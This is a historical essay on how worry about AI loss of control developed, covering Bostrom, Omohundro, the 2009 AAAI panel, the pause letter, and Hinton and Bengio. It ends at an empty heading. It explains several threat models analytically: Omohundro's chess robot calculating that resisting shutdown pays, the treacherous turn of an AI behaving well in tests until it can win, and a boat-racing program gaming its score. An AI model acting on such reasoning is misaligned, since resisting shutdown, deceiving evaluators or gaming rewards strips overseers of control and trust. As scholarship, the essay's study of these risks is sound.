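Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was one of the first prominent technologists to be frightened by this vision, which he heard from Kurzweil himself. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired*, Joy (2000) dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when the two men met in a hotel bar at a conference. Kurzweil gave him part of his forthcoming book, which included a passage arguing that people might drift into such dependence on machines that they could no longer risk turning them off. Joy found the passage persuasive, then discovered that it was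 by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's.

Joy warned about genetic engineering and nanotechnology as well as robots. He argued that nuclear weapons need rare materials and a large industrial effort, while the new technologies would need little more than knowledge, and their products could copy themselves. One malicious person or one accident might therefore do unlimited harm. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research.

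Kurzweil answered that a ban would deprive people of enormous benefits and drive the work underground, leaving responsible scientists without the tools to defend against it. This objection is serious for viruses, since a vaccine can protect people from them, but less convincing for superintelligence, because the defense Kurzweil proposed was more superintelligence.

Brown, a research director at Xerox, and Duguid, a historian of technology, replied by pointing to earlier forecasts. In the 1950s enthusiasts had promised a nuclear reactor in every home, while pessimists expected nuclear apocalypse. Brown and Duguid thought both groups had ignored how governments, markets and public protest would shape the technology. They also thought robots were far from autonomous, because people learn to think and speak by living among other people. Their criticism applies to Joy's confidence about the future,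 but it doesn't show that the dangers he described weren't real. Governments and protesters can restrain a technology only after someone has persuaded them that it is dangerous, which Joy was trying to do.

### Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, moved from one side of this argument to the other. In a 1996 essay, written when he was 17, he said he had had enough of a world in which 150,000 people died every day and wanted the Singularity as soon as possible. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with the entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its original purpose was to bring about superintelligence sooner by building an AI that could improve itself.

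Yudkowsky wasn't worried about what such an AI would want. He reasoned that if some things are truly right, a mind far better than ours would be far better at discovering them, and would then do them. In autobiographical essays published in 2008, he described how he gave up this belief. He had begun to work on what he called Friendly AI in case there was no moral truth for a machine to find. While trying to specify what a machine should value, he came to see intelligence as the power to steer the world toward any goal equally well, so a system could know everything about human morality and have no motive to act on it.

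By about 2003 Yudkowsky had decided that his earlier plan, if it had worked, could have killed everyone. The institute stopped trying to hasten superintelligence and began researching how to make it safe. His essays about this change are recollections, but his surviving writings from the 1990s show that he held the views he later renounced.

His fullest early statement of the danger is a chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. People expect an AI to be kind or resentful because every mind they have met is human, but he argued that human minds are a tiny sample of possible minds. An AI would not have to hate people to kill them, because they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He thought an intelligence explosion might be too quick to allow a second attempt. He made much the same argument in a 2025 book.

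The split was incomplete. Yudkowsky and Kurzweil both spoke at the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford in 2006, and the Singularity Institute kept running these meetings for years. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013.

### Bostrom's early papers

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who later wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), also began with a forecast. In "How Long Before Superintelligence?", written in 1997, he put the brain's computing power between Moravec's revised $10^{14}$ operations a second and $10^{17}$, a figure he got by counting the signals that pass between neurons. He argued that superhuman AI was likely within the first third of the twenty-first century.

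In 2002 he published the paper that defined existential risk as a category, which let people compare AI with asteroids, engineered diseases and nuclear war. He thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of such a disaster below 25 percent. His list included a badly programmed superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and converts the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. A 2003 paper describes the better-known version, in which a machine with the goal of making paperclips turns the Earth into paperclip factories. Both examples repeat Wiener's bottle factory scenario with a much more capable machine, which the owner can't switch off even after he notices the problem.

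In the 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that superintelligence could help prevent other disasters, such as the misuse of nanotechnology, and that building it as soon as possible, with great care, probably carried the lowest overall risk. Good had reasoned similarly during the Cold War.

### Omohundro's chess robot

Vinge had not explained why a machine would want to escape. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro offered an answer in "The Basic AI Drives", a 2008 conference paper. He argued that even without a survival instinct, a sufficiently advanced system with almost any goal would have reasons to protect itself, resist changes to its goal and acquire resources, because each of these would help it achieve the goal.

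His example was a robot that only wants to play chess well. Suppose its goal is to win as many games as it can, and it wins nine a day. Its owner intends to unplug it tonight. If it spends today playing, it gets nine more wins. If it spends today trying to disable the plug, it gets none today, but with probability $p$ it will succeed and play for another year. Resistance gives more expected wins if

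$$p\times 9\times 365>9,\quad\text{so}\quad p>\frac{1}{365}\approx 0.3\%$$

Even a very small chance of success is enough. By the same reasoning, the robot should take over a second computer, whoever owns it, if that would let the robot play twice as many games.

The calculation assumes that the robot values only wins and understands that it can be unplugged. Deep Blue, for instance, had no such understanding, because it calculated only chess positions. If the designers had made the robot count disobeying its owner as a loss of 10,000 wins, it would do better to play its last nine games and let him unplug it. Omohundro accepted that designers could counteract these drives, but argued that they would have to do so deliberately and correctly.

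In 2012 Bostrom gave a general version of the argument, now known as *instrumental convergence*. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent won't necessarily do what would be useful to it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that AI systems will pursue power so far that they permanently disempower humanity, and he thinks that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems show this.

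He is right that usefulness alone does not prove catastrophe, but his evidence that AI systems will have the necessary scruples is weaker. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to cure cancer faster, and it said it would not. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a system would act while pursuing a goal with real tools. Omohundro's argument is a good reason to take precautions, but it does not help much in estimating the probability of disaster.

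### What mainstream researchers thought in 2009

Hardly any of these people held a senior position in AI research. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, took up their claims in 2008, when its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. Horvitz chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 panel members, including Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun, whose driverless car had won a desert race in 2005. Moravec, Vinge, Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Omohundro were not among them.

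AAAI asked the panel to review concerns about "the potential for loss of human control of computer-based intelligences" and named Good and Vinge as sources of the idea. It also asked for advice on legal and ethical problems and on whether researchers needed guidelines. After months of discussion by email and phone, the members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975.

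That August, the chairs published their findings in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009). They reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming Singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The group that studied these questions suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. The panelists were enthusiastic about what AI would do for medicine, transport and education. They were more concerned about criminals or hostile governments using AI, for example in computer viruses that learn about their victims, and about uncertainty over who is liable when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake.

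The panelists still felt that more research on understanding and verifying the behavior of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that researchers could study how likely it was.

The panel was not a survey, and the chairs did not report how many members held each view. They also gave almost no argument for the low probability and did not discuss Omohundro's reasoning or Vinge's doubts about confinement. AAAI's page on the study has the interim report but no final one.

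The field's slow progress probably did much to reassure them. Horvitz and Selman wrote that AI scientists openly called their progress somewhat disappointing, and contrasted this with the rapid advances that had worried the biologists in 1975. In his later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel saw "no high urgency for immediate action". He noted that warnings of risk came from outside AI and seemed too alarmist. Robots still could not really see or hear, and he described even Thrun's winning car as having driven "blind".

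## How concern reached prominent scientists and technologists, 2010 to 2021

In 2012, three and a half years after the Asilomar panel met, computers became much better at recognizing images. In that year's ImageNet image recognition contest, programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the program's five guesses. A program by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto got 15.3 percent of the photographs wrong, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

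The Toronto program was a neural network with many layers, an approach called *deep learning*. It started with random weights, and training repeatedly changed each weight slightly in whichever direction reduced the error. After many passes through 1.2 million labeled photographs, the first layer responded to edges and patches of color, and later layers to more complicated shapes. Programmers in the 1960s had to supply such features by hand, but the network learned them from the photographs, which removed one of the obstacles that had stalled the early vision programs.

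In December 2013 DeepMind, a London company, described a program that learned to play seven Atari video games using only the screen's pixels and the score. It used the same method for all seven and played three of them better than a human expert. Google bought DeepMind the next month. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, had said in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", so at least one person building these systems was worried about them well before such concern became common.

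Go was a harder test than chess. A player has about 250 possible moves in a typical position, so looking four moves ahead means examining nearly four billion positions, compared with 1.5 million in chess. DeepMind's AlphaGo avoided examining most of these positions. One neural network, trained on human games and then by playing against itself, suggested promising moves. Another estimated who was likely to win from a given position. Newell and Simon had wanted this kind of selectivity in 1960 but couldn't write rules for it.

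Bostrom, who was known for taking machine intelligence seriously, wrote in 2014 that Go programs might beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at their recent rate. Progress was faster than he had expected. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016, and beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 14 months later.

AlphaGo's victory made confident forecasts of slow progress harder to trust, and Bostrom had already described in detail what might go wrong if progress was fast. The victory was not evidence that machines would resist their owners, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can practice it millions of times without breaking anything.

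### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom had published the two main premises in a journal before his book *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach a goal. With the later steps from the book, the argument runs:

1. How intelligent a system is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. Bostrom called this the *orthogonality thesis*. A system could be brilliant at planning and care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach.
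2. For most final goals, a system is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, keeps its goal unchanged, becomes more intelligent, improves its technology and gets more resources. This is instrumental convergence, as in Omohundro's example of the chess robot.
3. A superintelligence whose goal left out human welfare would therefore often have reason to take resources that people need and to remove anyone who might interfere.
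4. The first superintelligence might be so far ahead of everyone else that nobody could stop it.
5. Good behavior in tests would not rule this out, because a system with harmful goals would also have reason to behave well until it was strong enough to win. The first serious failure could therefore be the last.

The first step is a claim about what is possible. It is a good answer to the young Yudkowsky's belief that a superintelligence would discover what is right and then do it, but it doesn't show that engineers are likely to build a system with a dangerous goal. Bostrom thought simple goals like counting sand would be easier to program than human values, which made sense when people expected programmers to write the goal themselves. It is less clear what goals a system picks up when it learns from examples.

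Even a modest goal can lead a machine to have large effects. Bostrom considered a machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check again and again that there really were 32. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if the machine has nothing better to do and no penalty for using resources, it has no reason to stop. In this case, the designer could easily prevent the problem by penalizing resource use or by telling the machine that 99 percent confidence is enough.

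Bostrom also qualified the second step, noting that an agent with rivals of similar strength might gain little by grabbing resources, and he admitted that nobody fully understood such cases. This makes the fourth step very important. If one system gets far ahead of the others in days or weeks, people may have only one chance to design it correctly. If many systems improve together over decades, people will probably see smaller failures first and can learn from them.

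The fifth step was the newest to most readers. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the book, Bostrom imagines decades in which smarter driverless cars crash less and smarter military robots kill fewer bystanders. Everyone reasonably concludes that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more capable system in a closed environment, see excellent behavior, and release it. Bostrom calls what follows the *treacherous turn*.

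The turn can happen even if the system wasn't planning it from the start. In another of his examples, an AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do this only by being helpful and making money. Later it works out that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would be more reliable. Its goal never changed, so every earlier test accurately showed what it would do with fewer options.

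A common complaint about this step is that it makes the danger impossible to disprove, since safe and dangerous systems would both be expected to behave well. This is a real weakness of the argument, but it applies only to evidence from behavior. Researchers might learn to read a network's goals from its internal workings. They might also catch a system that is clever enough to think of deceiving them but not yet clever enough to do it well. Bostrom gave good reasons not to treat a passed test as proof of safety, but he did not show that a passed test is worthless as evidence.

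### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

The first widely read warning of this period appeared in the Independent in May 2014, two months before Bostrom's book. Stephen Hawking wrote it with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They used the release of *Transcendence*, a film about a superintelligent machine, to argue that people should not dismiss such machines as science fiction. They cited Good's argument for an intelligence explosion and said no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a brain does. AI might end war, disease and poverty, they wrote, but its long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all".

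In a 2014 article, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek compared humanity to someone who hears that a superior alien civilization will arrive in a few decades and replies that the lights will be on. The comparison assumes that superintelligent AI is certain to arrive, which many AI researchers doubted. The article made a stronger practical complaint that too little research was being done, and it could name only four institutes, all nonprofit, that did serious work on the problem.

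Russell mattered most to the argument's standing among specialists. He had co-written the standard AI textbook, whereas Hawking, though far more famous, had no special knowledge of computers. Few people as prominent in the field as Russell had publicly called loss of control a serious problem.

Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, brought the subject more publicity. The writer Paul Ford reported in *MIT Technology Review* that Musk, after reading *Superintelligence*, tweeted that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but that it looked increasingly probable that they were. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. In October 2014 Musk told an audience at MIT that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. That December Hawking told the BBC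 that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", and in January 2015 Bill Gates said he didn't understand why some people weren't concerned.

These men drew on much the same few sources, so their statements were not four or five independent judgments. But they made it respectable to discuss the idea outside the small circle that had kept discussing it since the 1990s.

Tegmark and others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. In January 2015 it brought AI researchers, economists and people worried about existential risk to a private conference in Puerto Rico. An open letter followed, calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and to ensure that AI systems do what people want. Thousands of people eventually signed it, including the founders of DeepMind and Yann LeCun, the head of AI research at Facebook.

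LeCun signed the letter but became one of the best-known critics of the idea that AI might take over, so signing is poor evidence that a researcher feared this outcome. The letter referred only to "potential pitfalls" and did not mention extinction. This mild wording helps explain why so many leading researchers signed. An accompanying document on research priorities did discuss loss of control, alongside unemployment, the law on self-driving cars and computer security.

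Musk gave the institute $10 million. That July it awarded about $7 million, including money from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, to 37 research teams. The grants averaged about $190,000, small next to the several hundred million dollars Google had reportedly paid for DeepMind, but they let academics, who were most of the recipients, work on safety without leaving the mainstream of their field. Russell opened a center for AI safety at Berkeley in 2016.

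In 2016, researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities made AI safety research look more ordinary. Their paper, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", discussed accidents with systems such as a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase to save time or cover up a mess instead of removing it. They said researchers could study such accidents without invoking superintelligence. OpenAI researchers soon produced an example when they trained a program on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle forever and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The program demonstrated Wiener's point that machines can follow instructions too literally, though anybody could switch it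 off.

### OpenAI's founders and the Asilomar principles

In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran a program that invested in startups, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. In December he and Musk announced OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges. Its founders wrote that human-level AI could do enormous good or enormous damage, and that they wanted a leading institution that did not have to earn a profit for investors.

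Their plan was to build advanced AI themselves and share the benefits widely. Musk said that the best defense against misuse was for many people to have AI, so that no person or small group could dominate everyone else. Wide access is a reasonable defense against a monopoly, but it does much less to prevent loss of control, because a system that nobody can correct is no safer when a thousand people have a copy. Bostrom similarly objected that if a button can do bad things to the world, you don't want to give it to everyone.

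OpenAI's founders also expected others, Google above all, to build such systems anyway. Vinge had used that expectation in 1993 to argue that bans would fail, and Altman and Musk used it to justify adding another competitor. If they were right, a careful laboratory at the front might improve the outcome, but it could also make the others hurry. OpenAI tried to address this in its 2018 charter by promising that if another careful project came close to building highly autonomous systems first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A group of its researchers left, partly over how to make such systems safe, and founded Anthropic in 2021, where they also chose to build large models.

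In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second conference, at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met in 2009. The participants approved 23 principles, each with at least 90 percent support. One was to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, since there was no consensus on them. Others were to plan against existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, and to strictly control systems that improve or copy themselves.

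The chairs of the 2009 panel had reported overall skepticism about an intelligence explosion. The contrast with 2017 looks dramatic partly because an institute devoted to existential risk chose the guests that year. A person could also accept every one of the 2017 principles while thinking catastrophe very unlikely. Still, researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI and leading universities had now endorsed the idea that the risk deserved planning.

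### Three objections and Russell's replies

Andrew Ng, a member of the 2009 panel who had become chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, said in 2015 that he didn't worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He asked how anyone could work productively on that problem when people had not even landed there.

Russell likened humanity's course to planning a move to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. He also asked whether, if astronomers saw an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in fifty years, we would wait until year 49 to start work. Ng's comparison to overpopulation on Mars and Russell's to an asteroid both assume the point in dispute, since overpopulation would develop slowly and visibly and the asteroid is certain to arrive. If the date is unknown and a solution could take decades, Russell is right that a danger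 being far off is not enough reason to wait. Ng's stronger point was his question about productive work, because early research on an unfamiliar technology can easily be wasted. The boat-racing program partly answers this objection, because by 2016 researchers had systems that pursued unintended goals and could experiment with ways to prevent this.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum, argued in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in "the next few hundred years". He wrote that deep learning could label a picture of a cat but didn't know what a cat is, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. It also gave machines no intentions. A Roomba circles a dirty patch of floor without knowing that houses or people exist. Brooks didn't expect faster computers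 to fill the gap, noting that people had flown for over a century before anyone could make a machine land on a branch like a bird. He thought that AI might, with spectacular luck, have the intentionality of a lizard in thirty years.

Brooks also joined an online debate that month about *The Myth Of AI*, a conversation in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier compared the economic effects of belief in AI to those of religion. Russell answered the sceptics there by recalling that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as moonshine in September 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. He wrote that the gap between "impossible" and "possible" can be hours instead of centuries.

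The anecdote is a good warning against confident denials, but it is little evidence of how soon human-level AI would come. Even Szilard had to wait more than five years for the discovery of fission. A better argument against Brooks's forecast is in his own essay, where he called the timescale "a completely open question" and cited Armstrong and Sotala to show that nobody could predict it. He relied partly on a comparison of experts and non-experts that Grace later found to be mistaken. If the date is unpredictable, nobody can be sure that it is centuries away. Deep learning has since produced language models that can explain how cats differ from dogs and salamanders, which Brooks thought the method could do little to achieve.

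Russell's other reply concerned malevolence. A machine needs no hatred and no consciousness to do harm, he argued, because a system that maximizes a score will often push anything the score leaves out to an extreme. Suppose a system divides 100 units of water between a factory, which gets $x$, and a town, which gets $y$, and its designer scores only the factory's output:

$$\text{maximize }\sqrt{x}\quad\text{subject to}\quad x+y=100$$

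The best answer is $x=100$ and $y=0$. Taking the town's last ten units raises the score only from about 9.5 to 10, but the system takes them anyway. If the designer had scored $\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{y}$, the system would have divided the water equally. Brooks's point about intentions doesn't rebut this argument. In *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute remarked that some participants had probably not had time to read Bostrom's book.

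Oren Etzioni, who directed the Allen Institute for AI, objected that the fears confused intelligence with autonomy, because a system can be very capable and still act only when asked. He is right about that, but it keeps people safe only if they choose not to build autonomous systems, and companies want such systems because they are useful.

In 2016 Etzioni asked 193 fellows of AAAI when they expected superintelligence as Bostrom defined it, and 80 replied. None expected it within ten years, six chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years, and 20 said never. *MIT Technology Review* ran his article under a headline saying that the experts didn't think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

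Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe pointed out that Etzioni had asked about dates, not danger. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey. They cited an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom that had asked about danger. Russell and Dafoe clearly had the stronger argument. Etzioni's figures are decent evidence that few senior researchers expected superintelligence soon, but they don't measure how many were worried.

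### What the *New York Times* printed

Eric Horvitz, who had organized the 2009 panel, also helped measure how the press wrote about AI. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) collected more than three million *New York Times* articles from January 1986 to May 2016. They kept every paragraph containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", which left more than 8,000. Three paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated each paragraph's relevance to AI and its optimism on five-point scales, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it contained.

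Coverage of AI fell to its lowest level in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009, three years before the ImageNet result. Fast and Horvitz weren't sure what caused the rise, but they noted the revival of neural networks and a front-page story about the Asilomar panel. Throughout the thirty years they studied, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one.

The share of AI articles that mentioned worries about loss of control more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. Concern about AI's effect on jobs also rose steeply, but so did hope for its use in medicine, so coverage could remain hopeful on balance even as worries grew.

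The loss-of-control finding rests on only 231 mentions in thirty years, fewer than eight a year. With so few, Fast and Horvitz counted a concern as present if a single annotator marked it. They checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI:

| Annotators required to agree | Labels that were correct | Correct cases kept |
|---|---|---|
| One | 81% | 100% |
| Two | 100% | 59% |
| Three | 100% | 18% |

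The 100 percent in the first row is automatic, because they looked for correct cases only among paragraphs that at least one annotator had marked. If the labels for loss of control were equally accurate, about 44 of the 231 would be wrong. Those errors wouldn't produce a rising trend unless annotators made more mistakes with recent articles.

A bigger problem is that the count measures how often loss of control came up, whether the writer believed in the danger or doubted it. The instructions gave the films *Terminator* and *Ex Machina* as examples of loss of control, so a film review could count. One of the paper's examples is a 2009 article about computer scientists debating limits on research that might lead to loss of human control. The article appears to describe the sceptical Asilomar panel.

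Later studies cover more recent years but measure somewhat different things. Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, analyzed 3,098 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo* published between January 2010 and May 2021. Coverage peaked in 2018, and its tone grew more critical. Articles about governing AI rose from two in 2012 to 84 in 2019. The risk they found most often was biased data, in 931 articles, followed by surveillance, in 756. Much of the criticism was about harm from systems already in use. They did not count loss of control, so their results can't show whether that worry kept growing.

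Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen (2022), in *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia?*, read 1,039 articles from the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* and found more optimism than pessimism overall, but a darker tone before 2000 than after. This seems to conflict with the finding of steady optimism, but their search terms and categories probably explain much of the difference. They searched for "automation" as well as AI, which brings in stories about lost jobs, and they classed articles about machines that didn't work properly as dystopian. A 1989 complaint that translation programs produced gibberish is pessimistic about AI, but it is nearly the opposite of fearing that machines will take over.

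### Why the press is a poor guide to public opinion

Fast and Horvitz treated the *Times* as a stand-in for the public because no comparable record goes back so far. To test this, they trained a program on their labeled paragraphs and ran it on Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015. Mentions of losing control rose there too. But people who discuss AI on Reddit aren't typical of the public either, and many had presumably read the same news about Musk and Hawking.

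A few writers can change a newspaper's article counts. Nguyen and Hekman found that one reporter, Cade Metz, had written close to 200 of the articles they studied, about 6 percent. Assigning him to a different subject would change the data even if readers' opinions stayed the same.

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) criticized earlier research for relying on the *New York Times* when most of the public mostly gets its news from free websites. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular free sites, covering the six months before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The share of articles with language about danger rose from 37.7 percent before the launch to 44.8 percent after it. In the sample of sentences they read, the increase came largely from mentions of fraud and other misuse, and from vague references to "AI risks"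 that didn't specify the risk.

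## Public warnings after ChatGPT, 2022 to 2025

ChatGPT unsettled journalists and some of the researchers who had invented its methods. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. It ran on a *large language model*, a neural network that learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. OpenAI had then adjusted the model to give the kind of answers that human raters preferred. ChatGPT could compose verse and find mistakes in computer code fairly well, though nobody had written rules for either task. OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023.

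### The pause letter of March 2023

Two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the Puerto Rico conference and the second one at Asilomar, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Work on existing and less powerful systems could continue. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose one if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also asked for regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

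The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" gave several reasons for a pause, including propaganda, the loss of fulfilling jobs and "loss of control of our civilization". People could sign for any one of these reasons, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many feared losing control.

Fortune (2023) counted over 1,100 early signatories of the open letter, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also signed, and the total eventually passed 31,000. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the first signatures included fake ones for Yann LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and the institute then began checking new signatures.

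No major laboratory paused. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, that same month. The request was hard to apply because nobody had agreed on how to measure whether an unfinished system was "more powerful than GPT-4". Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short, and he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt in an article for *TIME*.

### The objection about present harms

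The letter's first reference was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The paper described language models as systems that string together likely sequences of words without understanding them, and warned that they pick up the prejudices in their training text. Within days all four researchers disowned the letter. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, issued by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they wrote that the harms of AI "are real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy it. They wanted rules on transparency, accountability and the exploitation of workers. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts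 slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

Part of their complaint was that politicians thinking about extinction may have less time for people denied loans by biased programs. Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Their suspicion was reasonable in 2023, but later experiments found little sign of such a trade-off. Many remedies also address both concerns. For example, making companies liable for the harm their systems do gives them a reason to prevent both discrimination and disasters.

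Their complaint about blame is stronger. If people talk about "powerful digital minds", a company whose program wrongly cuts off someone's benefits can more easily blame the program. Weizenbaum had raised a similar worry in 1976. But someone can fear loss of control without excusing anyone, because a company that releases a system it can't stop is just as responsible for the result.

The "parrot" description is now a poor account of what language models can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, which require long chains of reasoning about unfamiliar problems. It also reports that models still invent facts and give harmful medical advice, so the warnings about present harms have held up better. Philosophers can still argue over whether the models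 understand anything, but a system could do a great deal of damage whether or not it understands.

### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three programmers who won the 2012 image contest, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Bart Selman had recalled that in 2009 the warnings came from outside the field, but Hinton was an insider who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Bengio and LeCun for their work on neural networks.

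Hinton told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", as quoted in DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*. He had also assumed that the brain worked better than any artificial network, so making networks more like brains would improve them. TIME reported that in February 2023 he had a "slow eureka moment" and decided that the digital design might already be better and just needed to be larger.

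He explained why in the abstract for a lecture at Cambridge, Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Two Paths to Intelligence* (2023). What a person knows depends on the connections in one particular brain and dies with it. A teacher can pass some of it on by getting a student to imitate the right answers, but this is slow. Identical copies of a neural network can share what they learn directly. Each of $n$ copies studies different data and works out how it would change the weights $w$. Every copy then applies the average of those changes:

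$$w_{\text{new}} = w+\frac{\Delta w_1+\Delta w_2+\dots+\Delta w_n}{n}$$

Bengio, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, adopts this argument and puts the speed of human speech at 39 bits a second. Suppose a network has a trillion weights and each change takes 16 bits to store. To read one set of changes aloud at the speed of speech would take

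$$\frac{16\times 10^{12}}{39}\approx 4.1\times 10^{11}\ \text{seconds}\approx 13{,}000\ \text{years}$$

Computers can send it in minutes. This comparison overstates the computers' advantage, because most of those bits carry little information, while a good teacher can get an idea across in a sentence. Still, the comparison is a good reason to doubt that machines would stop improving once they reached human level.

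Fast learning alone doesn't make a machine dangerous, so Hinton also used Omohundro's argument from 2008. In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown reports Hinton's explanation that a system able to set its own subgoals will soon find that "getting more control is a very good subgoal". Hinton had no solution and thought it naive to expect development to stop while companies and countries were competing. He did see some advantages in digital minds, suggesting in the University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* (2024) that they should be less susceptible to religion and war because they are immortal.

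Bengio had known the argument about control for years. He read a draft of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* and followed the reasoning, but it did not change how he felt about his own work, because he thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away". He also thought it would need methods nobody had invented yet, which made it hard to design safeguards in advance. When ChatGPT appeared, he first looked for its mistakes and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how rarely it failed. GPT-4 was better at reasoning, and Bengio thought its makers had probably changed little except the amount of computing and data. He was himself working on a way to close the remaining gap. By August 2023 he was 90 percent confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

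He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an autonomous system controllable. He also worried that criminals and hostile governments could cheaply adapt a harmless-looking model to their own purposes.

So neither man needed a new argument about control in 2023. In the 1970s, slow progress had made the danger seem remote to most researchers, and Bengio kept dismissing it for that reason until progress sped up. He wrote his account within months of changing his mind, so hindsight probably distorted it less than it did some of the founders' recollections. He admits that his thinking may be biased and that he found it painful to question the value of his career. Other researchers had the same reason to avoid the question, which might partly explain their calm but doesn't show they were wrong.

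### One sentence about extinction

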